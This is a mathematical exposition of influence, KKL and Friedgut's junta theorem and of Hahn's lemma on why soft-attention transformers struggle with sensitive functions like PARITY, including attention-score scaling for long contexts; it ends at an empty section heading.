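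O'Donnell's book shows that a two-valued function of degree $k$ depends on at most $k2^{k-1}$ tokens. This is because every nonzero influence is at least $1/2^{k-1}$, while the total influence is at most $k$. For example, if no input has more than two pivotal tokens, the degree is at most 4 by Huang's theorem, so the function depends on at most 32 tokens, even if the input has a million. A bound on average sensitivity gives a weaker conclusion, since Friedgut's theorem only provides a function of few tokens that agrees with $f$ on most inputs.

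Huang's theorem does not extend to real-valued outputs. The function $0.001 \cdot \mathrm{PARITY}$ has degree $n$, but each flip changes it by only 0.002, so its sensitivity is $n/10^6$ at every input. The theorem applies to a network with numerical outputs only after a threshold converts them to two values, and a threshold at zero turns this nearly flat function back into PARITY.

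## The Kahn-Kalai-Linial theorem and Friedgut's junta theorem

By the variance inequality, a two-valued function with balanced outputs has at least one token of influence $1/n$ or more. In 1985, Ben-Or and Linial asked whether every influence could be that small, while studying a problem in distributed computing in which $n$ players want to agree on a random bit although some may cheat. Each player announces a random bit, and a fixed function $f$ turns the announcements into the result. A cheat who waits to hear everyone else can choose the result whenever their own bit is pivotal, which happens with probability equal to the bit's influence. A good protocol therefore needs a balanced $f$ whose influences are all as small as possible.

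FIRST fails because player 1 alone decides the outcome. MAJORITY gives each player an influence of about $0.8/\sqrt n$. Ben-Or and Linial found a function, now called Tribes, that lowers every influence to order $\log n/n$. They conjectured that no balanced function improves on this by more than a constant factor.

### Tribes

Split the $n$ tokens into $m$ blocks, the "tribes", of $w$ tokens each. The output is +1 if at least one block consists entirely of +1s, and −1 otherwise. A token is pivotal when the other $w-1$ tokens in its block are all +1 and no other block is, so

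$$\mathrm{Inf}_i(\mathrm{Tribes}) = 2^{-(w-1)}\,(1-2^{-w})^{m-1}.$$

The outputs are balanced when $m \approx 2^w \ln 2$, because the probability that no block is all +1 is then about one half. Each input's influence is then about $2^{-w}$. Since $n = mw$, this is about $w\ln 2/n$, which approaches $\ln n/n$ for long inputs.

With 710 blocks of 10 tokens, $n$ is 7,100 and the output is +1 with probability 0.5003. Every token has influence 0.00098, which is seven times $1/n$ but a tenth of the 0.0095 for MAJORITY at this length. The total influence is 6.9, compared with 67 for MAJORITY.

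### The Kahn-Kalai-Linial theorem

In 1988, Kahn, Kalai and Linial, in *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions*, proved the conjecture. Their theorem, usually called KKL, provides a constant $c > 0$ such that every $f$ with outputs in {−1,+1} has a token $i$ with

$$\mathrm{Inf}_i(f) \ge c\,\mathrm{Var}(f)\,\frac{\log n}{n}.$$

For a balanced function, KKL improves on the variance inequality by a factor of order $\log n$, and the tribes function shows that no larger order is possible. Before KKL, Alon and then Chor and Gereb had improved only the constant in front of $1/n$. Kahn and colleagues also proved the stronger statement that the squared influences of a balanced function add up to at least order $(\log n)^2/n$.

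KKL is most useful when both outputs are common. If $f$ is +1 with a small probability $t$, its total influence is at least $2t\log_2(1/t)$, by an older inequality about the edges of the hypercube that *Influential Coalitions for Boolean Functions I* (Bourgain, Kahn and Kalai, 2024) takes as its starting point. AND, with $t = 2^{-n}$, meets this bound exactly. Once $t$ is as small as a power of $1/n$, the logarithm is of order $\log n$, so dividing the bound by $n$ gives a lower bound on the largest influence that matches KKL's up to a constant.

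### Why the influences cannot all be tiny

The proof uses the half-difference $g_i(x) = (f(x) - f(x^{\oplus i}))/2$. For a two-valued $f$, it is −1 or +1 at the inputs where token $i$ is pivotal and 0 everywhere else. If token $i$ has tiny influence, $g_i$ is zero almost everywhere, and such a function must have most of its Fourier weight on large sets. AND is the extreme case, because subtracting its usual value of −1 leaves a function that is nonzero at a single input and has its weight spread evenly over all $2^n$ sets. But a lot of weight on large sets means a large total influence, which $n$ tiny influences cannot add up to.

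An inequality called hypercontractivity, due to Bonami and Beckner, makes the first step precise. One version of it holds for every real-valued $g$ on the hypercube:

$$\sum_S 3^{-|S|}\,\hat g(S)^2 \le \Big(\mathbb{E}\,|g|^{4/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

The left side is the Fourier weight of $g$ after damping, which multiplies the weight on each set by 1/3 for every token in the set. For $g_i$, the average on the right is the probability of a nonzero value, so the right side is $\mathrm{Inf}_i(f)^{3/2}$. Without damping, the left side would be $\mathrm{Inf}_i(f)$, so at most a fraction $\sqrt{\mathrm{Inf}_i(f)}$ of the weight remains after damping. If the influence is 0.0001, at most 1% remains. Sets of three tokens or fewer have a damping factor of at least 1/27, so at most 27% of the original weight can be on them.

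Let $\delta$ be the largest influence. Adding the inequalities for all $n$ tokens counts each set $|S|$ times:

$$\sum_S |S|\,3^{-|S|}\,\hat f(S)^2 \le \sum_i \mathrm{Inf}_i(f)^{3/2} \le \sqrt{\delta}\; I(f).$$

For a bound in the other direction, take $k = 2I(f)/\mathrm{Var}(f)$. At most $I(f)/k$ of the weight, which is half the variance, is on sets larger than $k$. The other half is on nonempty sets of size at most $k$, where $|S|\,3^{-|S|}$ is at least $k\,3^{-k}$. The left side is therefore at least $k\,3^{-k}\,\mathrm{Var}(f)/2 = 3^{-k} I(f)$. Cancelling $I(f)$ and squaring gives

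$$\delta \ge 9^{-2I(f)/\mathrm{Var}(f)} .$$

This bound does not depend on the length of the input. A balanced function with total influence 2 has a token with influence at least $9^{-4}$, about 0.00015, even if the input has a billion tokens.

KKL follows from two cases. If $I(f)$ is at least $\frac19\mathrm{Var}(f)\ln n$, the average influence is at least $\frac19\mathrm{Var}(f)\ln n/n$, and some token has at least the average. If $I(f)$ is smaller, the last inequality gives a token with influence above $n^{-0.49}$, which is far more than needed. So $c = 1/9$ works with natural logarithms. With this constant, the theorem improves on the plain $1/n$ bound only for inputs longer than about 8,100 tokens, although treating the last steps more carefully improves the constant.

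### Coalitions and joint influence

KKL also limits how well a function can resist a coalition, which is a set of tokens whose values someone chooses after seeing all the others. Suppose that $f$ is monotone. Setting the most influential token to +1 raises the probability of output +1 by half its influence, which is of order $\log n/n$. We can then apply KKL to the function of the remaining tokens and repeat. After order $n/\log n$ steps, the output is +1 with probability 99%, or any other fixed level below 1. Each step gains less as the variance shrinks, so to push the failure probability to zero, Kahn and colleagues need an extra factor that grows with $n$, though it can grow as slowly as one likes. Functions that are not monotone are no harder to force, because one can replace $f$ with a monotone function that has the same mean and on which no coalition has more power.

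The theorem thus applies to any network, whatever its architecture, that makes a balanced yes-or-no decision about random bit strings. For each answer, there is a set of about $n/\log n$ tokens that can nearly force the network to give that answer. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for natural text, where the tokens are not independent.

Many functions are much easier to force. *Introduction to Boolean Analysis* (2025) explains that order $\sqrt n$ tokens are enough for MAJORITY. Tribes is easier to force in one direction than the other. In the example with 7,100 tokens, the ten tokens of a single block can always force +1, but forcing −1 means spoiling the blocks one by one, which takes 603 tokens to succeed with probability 90%. Ajtai and Linial constructed a nearly balanced function that resists coalitions of up to order $n/(\log n)^2$ tokens in both directions. It is not known whether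 any function resists coalitions of up to order $n/\log n$.

Larger coalitions do better. Applying KKL repeatedly gives a coalition of at most 10% of the tokens whose failure probability is at most some power of $1/n$. Chor conjectured in 1989 that it could be exponentially small. Bourgain and colleagues disproved this by constructing a function from many random clauses, each of which a few tokens can violate. For every coalition of fewer than, say, 49% of the tokens, the failure probability of this function is still at least a power of $1/n$. With half the tokens, the failure probability can be zero, because every balanced function has a set of $n/2$ tokens that can always force +1.

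A different question about sets is whether several tokens matter jointly. Przybyłowski (2024), in *KKL theorem for the influence of a set of variables*, uses a measure introduced by Tal, $\mathrm{Inf}_S(f) = \sum_{T \supseteq S}\hat f(T)^2$, which adds up the weights of all the products that contain every token in $S$. He proves that for every $d$ there is a set $S$ of $d$ tokens with

$$\mathrm{Inf}_S(f) \ge \frac{1}{10}\Big(\sum_{|T|\ge d}\hat f(T)^2\Big)\left(\frac{\ln n}{n}\right)^d .$$

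For $d=1$ this is KKL with $c = 1/10$, and for each fixed $d$ a more elaborate version of Tribes shows that only the constant can be improved. In three-bit majority, a pair of tokens has joint influence 1/4, which comes from the three-way product, but the same pair acting as a coalition can always determine the output. Biswas and Sarkar (2023), in *Influence of a Set of Variables on a Boolean Function*, compare four definitions that all agree for single tokens, and reject Tal's as a measure of influence. One of their requirements is that adding a token to a set should never lower the set's influence. Tal's definition violates this in FIRST, where the first token has influence 1 but the first two tokens together have influence 0. This drop is reasonable for a measure of interaction, and the theorem should be read as a statement about interaction.

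### Friedgut's junta theorem

KKL finds one influential token. In 1998 Friedgut proved that if the total influence is small, a limited number of tokens nearly determines the whole function. A function that depends on at most $k$ tokens is a $k$-junta, and with outputs in {−1,+1} its total influence is at most $k$. Friedgut's theorem is an approximate converse. If $f$ has outputs in {−1,+1} and $I(f) \le K$, then for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a function $g$ that depends on at most $2^{O(K/\varepsilon)}$ tokens and satisfies

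$$\Pr_x[f(x) \ne g(x)] \le \varepsilon .$$

The length of the input again plays no part. The $O$ in the exponent hides a constant that is the same for all functions.

The proof reuses the KKL inequalities. Let $J$ be the set of tokens with influence at least $\delta$, which has at most $K/\delta$ members. We first delete from the Fourier sum of $f$ the terms for all sets with more than $k$ members, which removes at most $K/k$ of the weight. We then delete the terms for the smaller sets that contain a token outside $J$. For one such token $i$, hypercontractivity limits their weight to $3^k\,\mathrm{Inf}_i(f)^{3/2}$, which is at most $3^k\sqrt\delta\,\mathrm{Inf}_i(f)$, so this step removes at most $3^k\sqrt\delta\,K$ over all tokens outside $J$. The remaining terms form a polynomial in the tokens of $J$, and its sign is the junta $g$. To keep the total deleted weight at most $\varepsilon$,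 we need $k$ of order $K/\varepsilon$ and then $\delta$ exponentially small in $k$, which makes the bound $K/\delta$ on the size of $J$ exponential in $K/\varepsilon$.

Biau (2026), in *Influence as soft sparsity*, works out the constants for monotone functions with outputs between 0 and 1. His $K$ bounds the sum of the average changes in the output, one for each token, which equals the total influence when there are only two output values. The cost of the deletions is then at most

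$$\frac{K}{4k} + \frac{K\,3^k\sqrt\delta}{12}.$$

Choosing the best $k$ and $\delta$ for a mean squared error of 0.1 gives these bounds:

| $K$ | Tokens that suffice for a mean squared error of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18,225 |
| 2 | about 106 million |
| 3 | about 207 billion |

An error of 0.1 is a lenient target, since always guessing 1/2 gives an error of 0.25 when the outputs are 0 and 1. The bounds can also be very loose. For example, a balanced two-valued function with total influence 1 depends on exactly one token, because the variance inequality then holds with equality. For practical input lengths, the theorem with these constants gives almost no information unless $K$ is about 1 or less.

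Better constants would help only so much, because Tribes shows that the bound must be exponential. The total influence of Tribes is about $\ln n$, so $n$ is exponential in $K$. Biau, citing O'Donnell's textbook, states that any function within a mean squared error of 1/10 of Tribes depends on at least order $n/\log n$ tokens. It needs this many because an all-+1 block can be anywhere. In the 7,100-token example, even the best function that reads only half of the blocks gets the output wrong on about 21% of inputs.

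*Towards a Proof of the Fourier--Entropy Conjecture?* (2019) points out that both KKL and Friedgut's theorem become trivial once the total influence reaches about $100\log n$. The junta may then contain every token. MAJORITY has a total influence of order $\sqrt n$, which exceeds this limit for long inputs, and it does depend slightly on every token.

Biau calls small total influence "soft sparsity", by analogy with linear regression, where bounding the sum of the absolute coefficients makes a model nearly sparse without fixing how many coefficients are nonzero. He uses it to bound how well one can learn such a function from $N$ noisy examples. His estimator first picks out the tokens that seem influential, then estimates the Fourier coefficients of small sets of them. Its mean squared error is at most a constant times $K/\sqrt{\log N}$, almost regardless of the input length. This bound shrinks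 very slowly, since squaring the number of examples divides it by only $\sqrt2$. But no method can do much better on every function in the class. For small enough $K$, even the best method has a worst-case error at least of order $K^2/(\log N)^{3/2}$.

### Larger vocabularies and rare tokens

Both theorems assume fair random bits, and their conclusions can fail for tokens with other distributions. For example, suppose a filter reads 1,000 words and returns −1 if a certain banned word appears anywhere, and +1 otherwise. If each position independently contains the banned word with probability 0.001, the output is +1 with probability 0.37.

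In 1992 Bourgain, Kahn, Kalai, Katznelson and Linial extended KKL to independent tokens from any alphabet, but they defined influence differently, as the probability that the other tokens leave the output undecided. Under this definition, every position in the filter has an influence of 0.37, since it can change the output whenever the banned word is absent everywhere else. If we instead resample the position and average the variance, as in the earlier definition for general alphabets, the influence is only 0.0015. For a filter with $n$ positions and a banned word of probability $1/n$, this is about $1.5/n$, without the logarithmic factor in KKL. So for large vocabularies, KKL holds if influence measures whether an adversary could change the output by choosing the token, but not if it measures the effect of replacing the token at random.

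The result on coalitions does not carry over either. One position can always force −1 by inserting the banned word, but a coalition of 50 positions can raise the probability of +1 only from 0.37 to 0.39, because it can't remove the word from the other 950. The 1992 paper nevertheless stated the result for coalitions as an easy consequence. Friedgut noticed that one of the paper's examples, essentially this filter, refuted the statement. He later conjectured that a small coalition can always force at least one of the two outputs.

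The conjecture remained open for more than twenty years. In September 2026, Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani proved it for every alphabet size in *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions*, with coalitions of order $n/\sqrt{\log n}$. Weeks later, *Small Influential Coalitions in $[0,1]^n$ via the Junta Theorem* (Friedgut, 2026) gave a simpler proof, which ChatGPT-6 Astra had found after Friedgut suggested which tools to try. This proof also reduces the coalition size to order $n/(\varepsilon\log n)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed failure probability. For fixed $\varepsilon$, this is the same order as for bits.

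In this setting each token is a random number between 0 and 1, and $f$ is monotone. The proof pins each token to an endpoint with a small probability $\rho$, and gradually moves the pinned tokens from 0 to 1. The probability of output +1 can rise by at most 1, and its rate of increase is the total influence (in the 1992 sense), so the total influence is at most $1/\rho$ at some stage. At that stage, the junta theorem gives a coalition that can force one of the outputs, with a size exponential in $1/(\rho\varepsilon)$. Moving every pinned token to the endpoint that favours this output cannot make the output less likely, and it adds at most about $2\rho n$ tokens to the coalition. With $\rho$ of order $1/(\varepsilon\log n)$, the junta theorem's coalition has at most $\sqrt n$ tokens, and the number of added tokens is of order $n/(\varepsilon\log n)$.

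The banned-word filter also shows that Friedgut's junta theorem fails for rare tokens. Its total influence under resampling is about 1.5 at any length, but no function of a few positions approximates it well. *On the Proof of Friedgut's DNF Conjecture* (Filmus and Minzer, 2026) gives a weaker result for bits that are 1 with a small probability $p$, using a decision list instead of a junta. A decision list is an ordered list of rules. Each rule checks a set of positions and fixes the output if all of them are 1, and the first rule that applies determines the result. If $f$ has total influence at most $K$, some decision list whose rules each check at most $2^{O(K/\varepsilon)}$ positions agrees with $f$ on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The number of rules has no such limit. The filter needs 1,000 rules, but each checks only one position. For rare tokens, then, small total influence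 means that a few occurrences, which can be anywhere in the text, are enough to determine the output.

### Numerical outputs

KKL does not hold for real-valued functions, such as a network's raw output. MEAN has variance $1/n$, so KKL would require a token with influence of order $\log n/n^2$, but every token has influence exactly $1/n^2$. KKL also fails for functions whose variance does not shrink with $n$. One example is the sum of the tokens divided by $\sqrt n$ and clipped to lie between −1 and +1, which has variance about 0.52 for large $n$. One flip changes the output by at most $2/\sqrt n$, so every influence is at most $1/n$, while KKL would require one of order $\log n/n$. Friedgut's theorem fails for the same function, because its total influence never exceeds 1, but for large $n$ any fixed number of tokens determines almost nothing about the output.

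If we replace the clipping with a threshold at zero, the function becomes MAJORITY, and each influence rises to about $0.8/\sqrt n$. KKL therefore guarantees an influential token for a sentiment classifier's "positive" or "negative" label, but not for the score that determines the label.

The proof depends on the function taking only two values, because the average of $|g_i|^{4/3}$ then equals the influence. For small fractional changes, this average is much larger than the influence. One fix is to replace the average squared change with the average absolute change, $A_i(f) = \mathbb{E}\,|f(x)-f(x^{\oplus i})|/2$. *On the maximal L1 influence of real-valued boolean functions* (Young and Pfister, 2024) shows that for every bounded function, some token has $A_i$ of order at least $\mathrm{Var}(f)\ln n/n$. MEAN satisfies this easily, with $A_i = 1/n$.

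Talagrand's inequality of 1994 uses both averages and holds for every real-valued function on the hypercube, with a universal constant $C$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) \le C\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\mathrm{Inf}_i(f)}{1 + \log\big(\sqrt{\mathrm{Inf}_i(f)}\,/A_i(f)\big)} .$$

Tokens with influence 0 drop out of the sum. Without the logarithm, this would be the variance inequality up to a constant. The ratio inside the logarithm is never below 1, and it is large when a flip usually leaves the output unchanged but occasionally changes it a lot. For outputs in {−1,+1}, $A_i$ equals the influence, and the denominator becomes $1+\frac12\log(1/\mathrm{Inf}_i(f))$. If every influence is below $1/\sqrt n$, each denominator is more than $\frac14\log n$, so the total influence must be at least of order $\mathrm{Var}(f)\log n$, which is the KKL bound. For MEAN, every flip changes the output by the same amount, so the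 ratio is 1 and the logarithm is 0. For the clipped sum, the ratio is about 1.2, so the logarithm barely improves the bound.

The same sampled flips give estimates of both averages for a network. A ratio near 1 means the token shifts the score a little on most inputs, so Talagrand's inequality adds nothing to the variance inequality. If the ratio is large, the token affects the score on only a small share of inputs, as in a two-valued decision with small influences.

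## Why soft attention gives each token an influence of order 1/n

The theorems so far hold for any function of $n$ tokens. A transformer with soft attention is more restricted because attention averages over the whole input, and a single term has little effect on the average when $n$ is large. Hahn's lemma bounds the effect of a single flip by a term of order $1/n$. The proof traces this effect through the layers.

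### The weight on a single token

Suppose every attention score lies between $-A$ and $A$. Each exponential in the softmax then lies between $e^{-A}$ and $e^{A}$, and the denominator, a sum of $n$ of them, is at least $n e^{-A}$. So

$$\hat a_{ij} \le \frac{e^{A}}{n e^{-A}} = \frac{e^{2A}}{n}.$$

Similarly, no weight is below $e^{-2A}/n$. With $A = 1$ and $n = 1000$, every weight lies between 0.00014 and 0.0074. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) concludes from such bounds that the ratio of the weights' entropy, a measure of how widely they spread, to its maximum, $\log n$, approaches 1 as $n$ grows. A head that concentrates on one token in a short text therefore spreads its attention over nearly all the tokens in a long enough one.

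$A$ does not depend on $n$ if the weight matrices are fixed and every vector in the network has norm at most a constant $F$, because the absolute value of each score is then at most $\|K^\top Q\|F^2$.

### One layer

Flip token $i$, and let $u_w$ be the distance by which the vector at position $w$ moves. Before the first layer, $u_i$ is the distance between the two token embeddings, and every other $u_w$ is zero. Suppose that at the start of some layer

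$$u_i \le P \qquad\text{and}\qquad u_w \le \frac{Q}{n} \ \text{ for every } w \ne i,$$

where $P$ and $Q$ do not depend on $n$. We want the same statement, with larger constants, at the end of the layer.

Take a head at a position $j \ne i$. Its output $b_j = \sum_w \hat a_{jw} V y_w$ changes for two reasons, and one is that the value vectors change. With the old attention weights, this moves $b_j$ by at most

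$$\|V\|\sum_w \hat a_{jw}\,u_w \le \|V\|\,\frac{e^{2A}P + Q}{n}.$$

Position $i$ may have moved a long way, but it has little weight, and the other positions have hardly moved.

The attention weights change as well, since the flipped token gets a new score. Hahn's published inequality leaves this out, but a lemma by Hahn and Rofin covers it. The score $a_{jw}$ changes by at most $\|K^\top Q\|F(u_j + u_w)$, and its exponential by at most $e^A$ times as much. Dividing by the denominator, and doubling because the denominator changes too, gives

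$$\sum_w \big|\hat a_{jw} - \hat a_{jw}'\big| \le 2\,\|K^\top Q\|\,F\,e^{2A}\,(u_j + \bar u),$$

where $\hat a_{jw}'$ is the weight after the flip and $\bar u$ is the average of $u_w$ over all positions. Here $u_j$ is at most $Q/n$, and $\bar u$ is at most $(P+Q)/n$ because only one position has moved far. The value vectors have length at most $\|V\|F$, so this second effect also moves the head's output by at most a constant over $n$.

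The residual connection adds $y_j$, which moved by at most $Q/n$, to the outputs of the $H$ heads. The sum then passes through the MLP. The MLP and layer normalisation with $\varepsilon > 0$ are both Lipschitz, meaning that each magnifies any change in its input by at most a fixed factor. The new vector at position $j$ has therefore moved by at most $Q'/n$ for some larger constant $Q'$.

The change at position $i$ may be large. The residual connection carries the whole change upwards, and the position's query changes too, so its heads may redistribute all their attention. But all vectors have length at most $F$, so the vector at position $i$ moves by at most $2F$, which serves as the new $P$. This completes the step, and the next layer can start from the new constants.

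### The whole network and the exempt token

After $L$ layers, the vector at every position except $i$ has moved by at most a constant over $n$. Taking the product with the fixed vector $v_{\text{out}}$ gives

$$|T(x) - T(x^{\oplus i})| \le \frac{c}{n} \qquad \text{for every input } x \text{ and every } i \text{ other than the output position.}$$

The bound must exempt the token at the output position $n$, because a network can switch attention off by setting $V = 0$ and pass $x_n$ to the output through the residual connections. Such a network can output the last token with the same confidence at any input length. If an end symbol occupies the output position, the bound covers all the ordinary tokens, including the one just before the end symbol. The proof does not depend on distance, because bounded scores can favour a nearby token over a distant one by at most a constant factor.

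In a model that masks later positions, position $j$ averages over only $j$ tokens, so flipping the first token can greatly change the early vectors. The same induction then gives a weaker bound at the last position, of order $(\log n)^{L-1}/n$, which still tends to zero.

The bound on single flips also limits the total influence. Each token has $\mathrm{Inf}_i(T) \le c^2/(4n^2)$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(T) \le I(T) \le \frac{c^2}{4n},$$

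where the first step is the variance inequality. MEAN, with $c = 2$, meets both bounds exactly. Over all inputs the output may range over an interval of length $c$, but on most random strings it lies within order $1/\sqrt n$ of its average.

### What the proof assumes

The weights and the number of layers must stay the same as the input grows. Token embeddings and positional encodings must also have bounded length, which holds for the usual sine and cosine encodings but not for an encoding that stores the position number itself. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) shows that attention's output can change at an arbitrarily high rate when one input vector is near zero and others are very large, and that bounding the inputs prevents this. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) points out that practical transformers normalise the vectors entering an attention layer, which confines them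 to an ellipsoid, so the condition is realistic.

The operations at each position must also be Lipschitz. An MLP with fixed weights always is, but layer normalisation with $\varepsilon = 0$ is not. Finally, the proof needs softmax. Hahn uses a different argument for hard attention. Entmax, a sparse alternative to softmax, can set most weights to exactly zero and keep attending to the same few tokens however long the text becomes.

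Even when all the conditions hold, the constant can be very large, because it contains a factor of $e^{2A}$ for each layer. With $A = 5$, this factor is about 22,000, so the bound on a single attention weight is uninformative until the input has more than that many tokens. According to Hahn and Rofin, Li and colleagues noted in 2023 that a bound covering all inputs cannot avoid this exponential dependence on the key and query matrices.

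### PARITY and nested brackets

Hahn applied the lemma to next-symbol prediction. In the PARITY task, an automaton generates random bit strings. It can stop only when the number of 1s so far is even, and then it does so with probability $p$. If it doesn't stop, it emits a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. The network reads the beginning of a string and predicts whether a 0, a 1 or the end comes next. Flipping the last bit of a beginning with an even number of 1s gives an equally likely beginning with an odd number. If the output position holds a separate symbol, this flip changes the network's final vector by only order $1/n$, so the network must give almost the same prediction for both beginnings.

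Its cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability it assigns to the true next symbol, therefore approaches that of a predictor ignoring the input. For $p = 1/2$ and long inputs, this is 0.31 bits per prediction above the minimum possible.

The other task uses two-bracket Dyck strings, in which round and square brackets must nest correctly. After `[()()`, the next closing bracket must be square, but if the first bracket were round, it would have to be round. A single earlier bracket always determines the type of the next closing bracket, and when the text so far ends in a closing bracket, that earlier bracket is not the last symbol. The network's prediction can then hardly depend on it, so its loss in choosing between the two closing brackets is a full bit, the same as for random guessing.

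Under Hahn's random grammar, the text so far ends in a closing bracket and still has an unmatched opening bracket with probability at least some constant $P_0$ at every length. In that case, the next symbol is a closing bracket with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is now the grammar's probability of opening a new pair. For long inputs, the cross-entropy is thus at least about $P_0(1-p)$ bits above the optimum. Unlike in the PARITY task, the network may still beat a predictor that ignores the input, for instance when the last symbol is an opening bracket.

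### Being right and being right with a margin

These results concern cross-entropy and do not rule out perfect accuracy. A network that always assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.5001 has perfect accuracy but a cross-entropy of almost one bit. Hahn explained that a proof that soft attention cannot evaluate Boolean formulas with perfect accuracy would settle a major open problem in circuit complexity. No such proof can exist for PARITY, because Chiang and Cholak constructed a two-layer transformer that is correct on every string of any length.

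In its first layer, a head with equal scores computes $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of 1s. The MLP at each position $i$ compares this with $i/n$, which is part of the positional encoding, and marks the position where $i = k$. In the second layer, one head leans towards odd positions and another towards even ones, and the difference between them shows whether the marked position is odd or even. For even $n$ the output is

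$$T(x) = \pm\frac{2\tanh c_0}{n^2},$$

with the sign giving the answer and $c_0$ a positive constant. At $n = 100$ the output is below 0.0002 in size, so the correct answer gets a probability of at most 0.50005. Chiang and Cholak implemented the network and found no errors on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, but its cross-entropy quickly approached one bit.

Requiring a margin rules out this kind of success. A network recognises a function with margin $\xi > 0$ if its output is at least $\xi$ on every string it should accept and at most $-\xi$ on every string it should reject. Any flip that changes the correct answer must then move the output by at least $2\xi$, but by the lemma it can move the output by at most $c/n$, so the network can succeed only at lengths up to $c/(2\xi)$. Scaling up $v_{\text{out}}$ would restore the margin, but the scaling factor would have to grow with $n$ (as $n^2$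 in this construction), so the weights would no longer be fixed.

By the variance bound and Chebyshev's inequality, the network reaches the margin for at least one of the two answers on at most a fraction $c^2/(4n\xi^2)$ of random strings. With fixed weights, this fraction goes to zero as $n$ grows, so for a balanced function such as MAJORITY, the network misses the margin on at least nearly half of all long strings.

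### One token can be too many

FIRST depends on a single token, but that token changes the answer, so the lemma applies to it just as it does to PARITY. Chiang and Cholak made this point with a network whose output position gives the first token a score advantage of $s$ over all others. The attention weight on the first token is then

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + n - 1},$$

and the output is this weight times $\pm\frac12$. The sign is always right, but the weight shrinks as the input gets longer. It stays up only if the advantage grows with the logarithm of the length:

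| Length $n$ | Advantage 5 | Advantage $\ln n$ | Advantage $2\ln n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.50 | 0.9999 |

This network has perfect accuracy only because the other tokens contribute exactly zero to the output, which training is unlikely to produce. Chiang and Cholak therefore also considered a version in which every token contributes its own value. The first token must then outweigh the sum of all the others, and it needs an advantage above $\ln(n-1)$ to do so on every string. With an advantage of 5, the network is right on all strings of length 100, but it gets about 7% of random strings wrong at length 10,000 and about 32% at length 100,000.

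Their experiments showed the same pattern. They trained small transformers on FIRST with strings of length 10, 30, 100 or 300 and tested them on strings of length 1,000. None generalised perfectly, and those trained on strings of length 10 did barely better than guessing.

Their remedy is to multiply all attention scores by $\log n$. A score advantage of 1 then becomes $\ln n$, which keeps the weight on the first token above one half, and a fixed rescaling of the output can make the cross-entropy arbitrarily small. The lemma no longer applies, because the scores now grow with the length. With this change, the transformers reached perfect accuracy on the long strings, whatever length they were trained on. When models were trained to translate English into Vietnamese on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones, scaling raised the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, from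 11.4 to 12.4. It made no significant difference when training and test sentences had similar lengths.

Scaling attention scores by $\log n$ lets a head single out one token among many. In Hahn and Rofin's example, a head scores every 1 at $\log n$ and every 0 at $-\log n$. Its attention is uniform on a string of zeros, but changing one symbol to a 1 gives that symbol at least $1 - 1/n$ of the attention. PARITY depends on every symbol, so a head can't compute it by finding a single token. Hahn and Rofin sketch a way to compute PARITY with nearly full confidence by adding a layer that magnifies the tiny output of a PARITY network, but that layer multiplies the scores by $n^2$.

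### How fast the scores should grow

Several methods for long texts now scale the attention scores. According to *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Qwen, SSMax and SWAN-GPT use a factor of order $\log n$, and YaRN uses $(\log n)^2$. Chen and colleagues analysed a simplified attention layer in which every vector has similarity 1 with itself and $\rho$ with every other vector. With a factor of $\gamma\log n$, the layer's behaviour changes abruptly at $\gamma = 1/(1-\rho)$. Below this value, the attention weights become uniform as $n$ grows. Too much scaling is also harmful, because above this value each token attends only to itself and the layer stops moving information between positions.

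The logarithmic rule does not always hold. Hayase and Karakida (2026) showed in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* that the critical factor depends on how many tokens score close to the top. If $N(t)$ tokens, counting the top one, score within $t$ of the highest score, the critical factor is the largest value of $\ln N(t)/t$. In the FIRST network, all the competitors trail by the same amount $s$, which gives the logarithmic rule, $(\ln n)/s$. If the scores behave like independent Gaussian numbers, a factor of about $\sqrt{\log n}$ is enough. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) finds that the factor must grow like a power of $n$ when random tokens get closer and closer to the head's query as $n$ grows.

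In Hayase and Karakida's tests on language models, the factor grew faster with $n$ in one case and more slowly in another than under the simple rule. Qwen-7B-Chat predicted best with factors between $(\log n)^2$ and $(\log n)^{2.5}$ on texts longer than its training length of 8,192 tokens. When a GPT model with 124 million parameters learned a separate factor for each position, the factors fitted $(\log n)^{0.4}$ to $(\log n)^{0.5}$.

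### Layer normalisation with positive ε

Hahn's paper did not treat layer normalisation explicitly. Kövér and colleagues did, for all weights in a bounded set and for $\varepsilon > 0$, as in practical implementations. One normalisation layer can magnify a change by a factor of at most about $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, regardless of the input length, so each flip still moves the vector at the output position by at most order $1/n$.

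They conclude from this that for any margin $\xi$, such a transformer recognises no non-constant function at all lengths. A series of single flips can turn any accepted string into any rejected one, and at least one of these flips must change the answer. That flip must change the output by at least $2\xi$, which is impossible once $n$ exceeds a constant divided by $2\xi$. This rules out AND and MAJORITY as well as FIRST and PARITY.

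Kövér and colleagues also count the functions that transformers of a given shape can recognise at one fixed length. With $M$ parameters, the number is at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{C\,\mathrm{diam}(\Theta)}{\xi}\right)^{M},$$

where $\mathrm{diam}(\Theta)$ is the largest distance between two allowed weight settings, and $C$ limits how fast the output can change as the weights change. Neither depends on the length. To prove the bound, take two settings that recognise different functions. On some string their outputs differ by at least $2\xi$, so the settings are at least $2\xi/C$ apart. Balls of radius $\xi/C$ around such settings do not overlap, and only a limited number fit into a bounded region.

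Suppose the bracket equals 100 and $M$ is 1,000. The bound is then $10^{2000}$, while there are already about $10^{2466}$ two-valued functions of 13 bits. For real models the count is less of a restriction than it seems, since $M$ weights stored as 32-bit numbers have at most $2^{32M}$ settings and so give at most that many functions at any length. The proposition also limits the number of functions when the weights have unlimited precision.

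### Models with a finite context

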